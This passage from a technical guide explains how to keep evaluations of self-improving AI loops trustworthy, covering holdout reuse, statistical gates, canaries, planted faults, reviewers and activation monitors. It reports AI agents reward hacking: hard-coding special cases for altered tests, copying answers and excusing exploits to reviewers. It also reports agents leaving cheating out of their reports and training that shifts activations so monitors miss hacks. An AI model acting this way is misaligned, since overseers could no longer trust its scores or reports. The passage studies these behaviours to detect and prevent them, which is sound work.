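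A test becomes unreliable much faster if the proposer can see its items. Gao and colleagues ran a loop that used the same 20 questions to propose changes and to decide which to accept. Averaged over five runs, the score on those questions rose by 24.4 points. On separate test questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after one round, and by round 10 the agent scored 2.2 points lower than at the start. One accepted change stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album together with its answer. The note also came up for an unrelated question containing the word "album" and changed which passages the agent received, so the agent no longer got the one it needed.

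### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a way to consult a held-out set many times. Their method, Thresholdout, answers questions about averages, such as a model's pass rate:

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the method adds random noise, return the training average.
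3. Otherwise, return the held-out average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points. If a version scores 80 on the training set and 79 on the held-out set, the proposer receives the answer 80, which it already knew. If the scores are 90 and 80, it receives a noisy figure near 80, and the budget falls by one. The proposer therefore learns something new about the held-out set mainly when it has overfitted.

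The noise makes the answers differentially private, so replacing any one held-out item would barely change the probability of any answer. A candidate built from them therefore can't depend much on particular items. This guarantee holds however the proposer chooses its questions, provided that the held-out items are independent draws from the population of interest and the proposer has no other access to them.

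### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their method for competitions, where contestants need to know only their best result so far. The organiser chooses a step size, and the Ladder handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the best previous error rate by more than the step, publish the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step.
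3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

With a step of 1 point and a previous best of 30 percent, a submission with an error rate of 29.4 percent gets the answer 30, and one with 28.6 percent gets 29. From a small fluctuation, the submitter therefore learns only that the submission did not clear the step, and the published rate can fall only a limited number of times. In the worst case, the error in the published best grows roughly with (log(k)/n)^(1/3). Multiplying the number of submissions, k, by 1,000 hardly changes the logarithm, but it would increase the gain from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard by a factor of about 32.

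Another version doesn't require anyone to choose a step size. It publishes a result only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own system, although that contest had shown little overfitting.

The Ladder also assumes that test items are independent and that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A loop with nine parallel agents should therefore have them share one Ladder.

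The Ladder is too weak for a gate because it keeps the best published score close to the truth but does not guarantee that each new best is a real improvement. Blum and Hardt say their one-standard-error rule corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, so in a single fair comparison it would accept roughly one useless change in seven.

### What later studies found

In practice, reused tests have stayed more reliable than the worst-case theory suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review earlier work that found little substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. They then had Claude-based research agents develop models on eight datasets, some for several hundred iterations. When the agents saw only a score for each model, results on the reused validation set stayed close to those on a separate set. Replacing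 the score with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", did no harm on any dataset.

The results suggest that successful strategies are usually simple. A fresh agent that received a 32-token summary of the strategy and no validation data matched the original agent to within 5 percent at 38 of 41 checkpoints. An improvement that depended on quirks of the validation items would not fit into such a short summary.

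When the researchers instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10 percent better on validation data than on separate data. A fresh agent with a short summary could not reproduce any of these 38, and it also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. Developers could use the same check on a loop if they suspect that repeated use has made its test unreliable.

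The guarantee still weakens with use. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and one-bit answers, the margin of error is 2.4 points for the first accepted model and 4.7 points for the seventh. By the same formula, a test with 400 items would have margins of 8.4 and 16.6 points.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turned this idea into a gate called REUSE. The proposer learns only which candidate won, if any. For any given history of such decisions, the next candidates do not depend on the hidden items in any other way, so an ordinary statistical test remains valid. REUSE counts all the possible histories and divides the permitted error among them. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, each candidate gets the error allowance

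δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the permitted chance of accepting even one false improvement during the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. The smallest gain the gate can reliably detect is about

√(2d·ln(2/δ)/n)

With α = 0.05, eight candidates per round and 2,000 items, 10 percent of which have differing results, the smallest gain the gate can detect is 2.7 points in the first round and 4.5 points in round 10, after two acceptances.

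REUSE was tested on a loop that improved a classifier over 200 rounds, with 30 runs and 2,000 hidden items. A gate that accepted the best-scoring candidate made about 390 promotions, of which 75 (19 percent) brought no improvement on a separate set. REUSE made about 96, all of them real improvements. The average gains of the final classifiers were nearly the same, at 7.04 and 7.02 points. In that experiment, the false promotions affected the reliability of the record more than the final result.

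A classifier can be tested on an item quickly, whereas an agent may need an hour for each task. Gao and colleagues had only 200 validation items and used 40 in each round. Under these conditions, one strict statistical gate accepted no changes in any run. Their own gate, TRUST, avoids this by tolerating some harm. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by 10 points or more. When they set the tolerance to zero in one of the six test settings, TRUST accepted no changes either.

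With the tolerance, an average of 2.8 percent of the changes TRUST accepted brought no improvement on 300 test items, compared with 45.6 percent for a gate that accepted any higher score. Some of the changes in the second figure may have been real gains too small for 300 items to detect. The average final gains were again close, at 24.8 and 23.6 points. But the looser gate's worst drop averaged 5.0 points, compared with less than 0.1 for TRUST, so stopping it at a bad moment could leave developers with a much weaker version.

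### Reading the scores together

If the gate selects on the hidden score, that score will rise with every accepted change, whether or not the system has really improved. Comparing the score with the other measurements is more informative, and the designers should decide beforehand how they will respond to each pattern.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and hidden scores both rise | The gains carry over to unseen items | Continue until the hidden test's budget runs out, or until a set number of rounds brings no detectable gain |
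| Visible score rises, hidden score stays flat | The proposer is overfitting or exploiting the visible test | Stop, return to the last version with a clear hidden gain, and read the later changes |
| Both rise, real outcome stays flat | Both tests share a wrong idea of the target | Stop, and change the measure before running another round |

The sealed test has no row because a test that can stop the loop is no longer sealed. If the sealed test shows no gain after the run, the developers should not claim one. They then need a new hidden test, and also a new sealed test if they use the result to plan the next run.

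A flat hidden score is evidence against a real gain only if the test could have detected one. Suppose the visible score has risen by 10 points and the hidden score by 1. With 400 paired items and a standard error of 1.6 points, the real gain is probably between −2 and 4 points, so the loop should stop. With 19 items, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the real gain could be as large as the visible one. The designers would need more items before applying the rule.

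A sudden jump on one test is as suspicious as a flat score on hidden tests. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at the AI company Poolside that gained 20 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. The gain would have put the model first on the leaderboard, but other benchmarks showed no similar improvement. The team looked for an exploit and found that the task files still contained each project's version history.

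The help-desk example fits the last row of the table. Suppose the company had asked 400 randomly chosen customers after each round whether their problem was solved. The 7-point fall in round 4, from 61 to 54 percent, would be twice the standard error of the difference (3.5 points), enough to justify a second survey. By round 5, the fall would be 16 points, too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

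Such a survey also becomes less reliable as the loop uses it to choose between versions. It stays reliable for longer if its result can only stop the loop, because each survey then gives the loop at most one bit of information.

### Two benchmarks that hide the final score

Two recent benchmarks for AI research agents separate the score the agent can see from the score that determines its result. In *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent has four hours on one graphics chip to improve the training algorithm in a research project. It can check a low-compute proxy score any number of times. It then submits only its code, which the harness runs from scratch for up to 12 hours before a fixed evaluator scores the resulting model.

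The difference between the hidden score and the proxy varies by task. In one task, the agent can see 512 of the 2,985 answer pairs used in the final test. In another, the proxy is a set of mathematics problems and the final test comes from a harder competition. Chi and colleagues describe the separation as one "of access and timing rather than of sample disjointness". An agent can therefore overfit to the shared items in some tasks, but it can never check a candidate against the hidden score.

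On their scale, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent did worse than the original algorithm or produced nothing usable. Noise probably accounts for some of these failures. One task has 175 test problems and a baseline of 12.7 percent, so the standard error could be as high as 2.5 points, and many attempts fell within a point of the baseline.

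*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a larger benchmark that Scale Labs released on 2 December 2026, with 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development. Agents can run a validation script as often as they like, but the graders score the submission on a test the agent never sees. They copy only the submission into a clean environment, which keeps out altered scoring files and stored answers left elsewhere in the workspace. Before accepting a task, the organisers require a clear statement of what should carry over from validation to the hidden test.

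The score is the share of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11 percent of problems and the agent solves 74 percent, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points between the baseline and a perfect score, or 71 percent. Each model's result on a task is the average of three attempts, so one lucky run counts for only a third. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7 percent of the gap and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 percent. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on pre-training tasks.

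Both benchmarks protect the hidden score during a single attempt, but developers can still use the published results to choose between models or training methods. Chi and colleagues also designed their scores to be detailed enough to serve as a training reward. For an agent trained that way, the final score would become the proxy it optimises, and its developers would need a new test to tell whether it had improved.

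## Checks that test the evaluator itself

Hidden and sealed tests show whether a gain carries over to new items, but only if the evaluator works. Developers can check the evaluator by giving it inputs whose correct scores they already know.

### Canary cases

A *canary case* is a test item that no honest system can pass. The name comes from computer security, where a canary token is a credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use points to an intruder. In a suite of 47 cases with one canary, an honest system can score at most 46, and a score of 47 triggers an audit before anyone promotes the change. PROCTOR's developers adopted the method after a faulty test case exposed agents that were copying answers.

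*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* points out that a canary detects a leak by its effect, so it also covers routes that nobody thought of. But it can miss a partial leak. If an agent finds a random 30 of the 47 answers, there is a 64 percent chance that the canary's is among them. With three canaries, the chance of catching at least one rises to 96 percent. Passing a canary should trigger the alarm even when the total score is not perfect, because an agent that passes it and fails ten ordinary cases has still cheated. An agent that recognises the canary can also avoid detection by failing it on purpose.

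Developers also have to check that the canary is impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a language model alter the tests of coding tasks to contradict the task description, either by changing one expected value or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. On SWE-bench, the researchers then ran the original solution and an empty one against the altered tests, and discarded any task that either solution passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the tasks with one changed value and 3.4 percent of those with contradictory tests. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to try to prove that no program can satisfy both the description and the tests.

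Some kinds of canary detect cheating that others miss. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 90 tasks with one changed value and 90 with contradictory tests, and let it see the tests. The model passed 39 of the tasks with a changed value, always by adding a special case to its program. It passed none of the tasks with contradictory tests, which a single special case cannot satisfy. A developer who used only contradictory tests would have concluded that the model did not cheat. Adding "This session is recorded." to the prompt cut the number of cheats on 60 tasks from 22 to 6.

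In a self-improving loop, canaries should not count towards the gate's score, and the proposer should not receive them as failures to repair. Otherwise the loop would reward the first change that passes them by cheating.

### Dummy submissions

A dummy submission is a fake candidate that the evaluator should score low, such as an empty answer, a constant answer or a deliberately damaged one. Developers can also submit the answer key, which should get full marks. These checks need little compute because no model has to do the task.

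Checks on an evaluator can reveal large faults. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and in some of its tasks the right response is to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter it was supposed to summarise and stopped without writing anything. The harness's own validity check marked the submission invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score.

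*BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, tested both ends of its scoring scale. The answer keys scored about 1.0. The low-end tests were an empty folder and a report that described a complete analysis but came with no output files. The report scored zero. Submitting such a report is especially useful for a loop with a judge model, because it shows whether a fluent description can earn credit without the work it describes.

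A dummy that gives every input the same rating would have exposed the code-quality metric that rewarded a rating of 3 for everything. In the help-desk example, testing an assistant that closed every ticket immediately would have shown before round 1 that the measure was wrong, because that assistant would have scored 100 percent.

Dummy candidates reveal only gross faults in an evaluator. A judge that rejects empty answers may still reward stock phrases. A deliberately damaged candidate is more informative if the damage is small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers corrupted one database entry in a run that had passed τ-bench. The score fell from 1 to 0, so the scorer could detect a wrong action even though it let some empty runs pass.

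### Planted faults

Software engineers have long tested their test suites by breaking programs on purpose, a method called mutation testing. It works for other evaluators too:

1. Take an output that is known to be good.
2. Introduce one fault.
3. Confirm that the fault makes the output worse.
4. Run the evaluator.
5. Repeat with other faults, and divide the number the evaluator reported by the number planted.

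Cao, Deng and Kersting found that agents' own checks missed more than half of the failures in four of five tasks.

Breaking results down by type of fault shows where an evaluator is weak. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), a judge model graded diagrams of the concepts in a software system and how they relate. It was poor at noticing relationships that pointed the wrong way. The method also agreed with human annotation on which prompts and models worked better. *Mubric* (2026) uses the results to repair the evaluator by having a language model revise any rubric that penalises a damaged answer too little, then running the test again.

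A perfect result on a few planted faults leaves an evaluator's true detection rate uncertain. An evaluator that reports all 20 planted faults could still have a true rate as low as 86 percent, because at that rate it would report all 20 about one time in 20.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) stresses that the faults also have to resemble real ones. In Ghosh's experiments, a set of fixed rules searched the agents' logs and files for cheating. Ghosh scripted 140 cheats, some with heavily disguised code, and the rules missed only one of them besides those that hid the answers behind a hash (a scrambled form of the text). But the rules missed 28 of the 55 cheats that Claude models had come up with themselves. Many of these were simpler than the scripted ones. For example, a program might return a fixed answer whenever the input was zero, which left no text copied from the test for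 the rules to find.

### A run with nothing to fix

A loop can also report failures that never happened. The reverse control tests for this by giving the proposer only successful runs, so the right response is to change nothing.

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built such a test around a simple board game. Five language models read records of games and chose which guards to add to the program around the player. One guard blocked illegal castling, a move the game's move generator could not produce. Every move was labelled as legal or illegal, and exact checking code could confirm any violation. Each condition had 60 runs.

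| What the models saw | Runs that added the castling guard |
|---|---|
| Illegal castling, inserted by the researchers | 60 |
| Legal moves without a pattern | 0 |
| Legal moves, with one square repeated by chance | 15 |
| The same, plus a note that the rules were complete | 0 |
| The same, with an instruction that did not presuppose failures | 0 |

In the 15 runs, the models' output described the repeated moves as probably breaking a special rule. Many board games restrict repetition, but this game did not. Three patterns that match no familiar rule, such as moves to the corner squares, produced no castling guards in 180 runs.

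The researchers then put the models in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. The gate accepted any change that did not lower the score, which was already perfect. The useless guard was in 1 of 60 systems after the first round and in 11 after the fourth, even though the instructions no longer presupposed failures. On games with some real failures, a stricter gate that required a higher score still let the guard into 2 of 60 systems, because the models had proposed it together with useful guards.

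A third rule kept it out of all 60 systems. The proposer had to cite a game in which something went wrong, and the checking code had to confirm that the new guard prevented that failure. All 60 systems still acquired both useful guards.

One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 inventions outside the loop, so the rate is weak evidence about models in general. The castling guard did no harm in the game, whereas a useless guard in a real product takes time to run and may block legitimate requests. The third rule relied on exact checking code, which most loops don't have. A judge model could confirm the cited failure instead, though less reliably. Even without that confirmation, requiring a citation would give reviewers something to check.

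A system can pass a reverse control through inactivity rather than restraint. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated collection of medical data for testing AI scientists, includes a version with nothing to discover. Agents that proposed nothing earned 15 points, but six of the eight runs that earned them had ended without submitting anything. The control should therefore require an explicit statement that no change is needed, and the same system should also be tested on a run with a real fault.

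### Auditing accepted changes

The largest jumps in score are the best place to start an audit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 and Poolside's training run both showed unusually large jumps.

Auditors can then remove an accepted change and rerun the tests. If the score stays the same, the change was probably useless, like the castling guard, though another change may be doing the same job, in which case the score falls only when both are removed. Even if the score falls, the change may be an exploit. For example, restoring the markers that agent 114 had deleted would have ended its perfect score. Auditors need a separate measure to tell an exploit from an improvement.

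Evaluation also needs records that the system cannot alter. In Ghosh's set-up, the agent worked in an isolated container without network access. After the container stopped, the harness copied the agent's files and ran hidden tests on the copy. A program outside the container signed a record of every tool call. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting the transcript stored with the agent hid two calls from a simple automated reviewer, but the signed record still contained them. The signed record is a precaution, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not alter its transcript in any of 40 runs.

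Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating to almost nothing but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access preserved their legitimate performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write special cases for the tests.

Asking the agent what it did is one of the easiest audits. When Ghosh requested a final report, all 55 cheating agents disclosed the special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases. But these agents had nothing to gain from hiding it. A loop that rejected changes based on such reports would favour agents that left the cheating out.

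### How often reviewers catch reward hacking

Language models vary widely as reviewers:

| Study | What the model reviewed | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | Short programs, with the full record | 100% (55 of 55) |
| Zhong and colleagues | Short programs | 86–89% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Larger projects, reviewed by Claude Opus 4 | 57–65% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Larger projects, reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 42–50% |

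Changes to a large project are harder to judge, partly because the agent can offer a plausible excuse. In one case, the task was to stop using outdated settings, but the agent's code gave them priority because the altered test required it. The agent called this backward compatibility, and the reviewer accepted it.

Missing evidence can make a reviewer useless. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw the agent's actions and the result, but no records from the scoring side, missed 65 percent of the hacks and flagged 62.5 percent of the legitimate runs. In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent wrongly concluded that a page did not exist, without opening the file that would have corrected it. Two judge models that saw only the question and the answer gave the answer scores of 0.90 and 0.85.

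Evaluators can detect hacks better when they compare several runs. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested models on 517 synthetic coding sessions, about half of which contained a hack. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45 percent when given one session at a time and 63 percent when given several to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single sessions but missed most of the hacks. Models also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the session had accepted the result.

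Rates for human reviewers are harder to find, because most of these studies use human verdicts as the standard. The three engineers who reviewed the sessions for Deshpande and colleagues agreed well on which ones contained hacks (kappa 0.78). In the *EvilGenie* study, people checked 27 suspicious solutions, but Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that they could not review every solution the automated methods had passed. A hack that all of those methods missed could therefore have gone uncounted.

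Even a good reviewer raises many false alarms when hacks are rare. Ghosh's judge flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, or 2.5 percent. At that rate, if 20 of 1,000 changes were hacks and the judge caught them all, it would also flag about 24 honest ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

### Monitors that read a model's internal states

A monitor can also look for reward hacking in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The simplest such monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. Developers normally need examples of the model misbehaving to train a probe. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prepare a monitor in advance.

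The researchers started with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that almost never cheated on their coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 1,000 sample solutions, half of which used an exploit, and the researchers trained the monitor on GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it read them. The monitor condenses the activations up to each token into 128 numbers, one of which is a hacking score. The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning in an environment with three known loopholes, after which it cheated in about half of its answers.

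The unchanged monitor still worked. A random hacking token scored higher than a random ordinary one 99.5 percent of the time. The monitor flagged an answer if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. On 553 new answers, it caught every hack and raised 14 false alarms. In ten of those false alarms, a judge model also found passages about hacking, for example where the monitored model had decided to cheat but ran out of space before writing any code.

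These results are excellent, but the test was narrow. It covered one small update to one model, and the researchers knew all three exploits beforehand. The people who designed the sample solutions had also read some of the later model's answers, though they did not give those answers to Claude.

The monitor could stop working if training targeted its scores. In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised high hacking scores directly, so training could lower them by changing the model's weights. By the end, the monitor no longer flagged known examples of hacking. When they instead lowered the reward for flagged text, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs and the monitor still worked. A simple probe suppressed hacking about as well.

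Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had less success with reward penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on coding tasks where it could overwrite the tests. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, whether the penalty came from a probe or a judge model. With the probe, the model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, and then its activations shifted so that the probe recognised hacks less often. When the judge set the penalty, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5 to 29 percent.

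The researchers also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. One that was 70 percent accurate did at least as well as real monitors that had been more accurate before training, because random mistakes leave no pattern for the model to exploit. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty. The two studies used different models, monitors and penalties, so it is unclear why one had more success.

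A gate that rejects flagged changes also favours changes the monitor misses, though less directly than training does. Using a monitor only to stop the loop and call a person is safer. Monitors of this kind also need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

### An audit plan for the help-desk loop

Suppose the help-desk company starts again with a better proxy score. A simulated customer brings each of 200 test problems to the assistant, and a judge model decides whether the assistant solved it. Each conversation costs 10 cents, including the judging. In a week, the loop runs 20 rounds, which cost $400 in total, and usually accepts four changes. Staff time costs $60 an hour.

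| When | Check | Cost per week | What stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | Compare the scoring code and labels with a protected copy | Almost nothing | Any difference |
| Every round | Three canaries that require a code found only in the answer file | $6 | A pass on any canary |
| Before each acceptance | A second model reads the change and the full logs | $4 | An exploit that a person confirms |
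| Weekly | 100 dummy answers, half empty and half "Your problem is solved" | $2 | More than two passes |
| Weekly | 20 conversations with planted faults and 20 sound ones | $4 | Four or more wrong verdicts in either group |
| Weekly | Five requests for changes, based only on successful conversations | $5 | A proposed change in two or more of the five |
| Weekly | Remove each accepted change and rerun the tests | $80 | Nothing, but staff review changes that made no difference |
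| Weekly | A person spends two hours on the largest gains | $120 | A gain that did not come from solving problems |
| Weekly | Ask 400 customers whether their problem was solved | $400 | A fall of 7 points, confirmed by a second survey |

The checks cost $621 a week, more than the loop itself. The survey accounts for almost two thirds of that, but it is the only check that involves real customers. A monthly survey would save $300 a week, but the loop could then run for 80 rounds in the wrong direction before anyone noticed.

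Staff should plant the faults in new conversations with the current assistant, because a judge that worked well on the original assistant's answers may miss faults in answers written in the style the loop has since produced. If the judge normally catches 95 percent of faults, it will miss four or more of 20 by chance in fewer than 2 percent of weeks. If its true rate has fallen to 70 percent, the check will stop the run 89 percent of the time.

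The removal test is less precise. If removing a change alters the result in a tenth of the conversations, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a useful change may appear to make no difference. Staff should therefore also rerun the failed conversations the proposer cited when it suggested the change. If the assistant now handles those equally well without the change, staff can delete it.

When a check stops the run, staff should repair the evaluator and then retest every change accepted since that check last passed.
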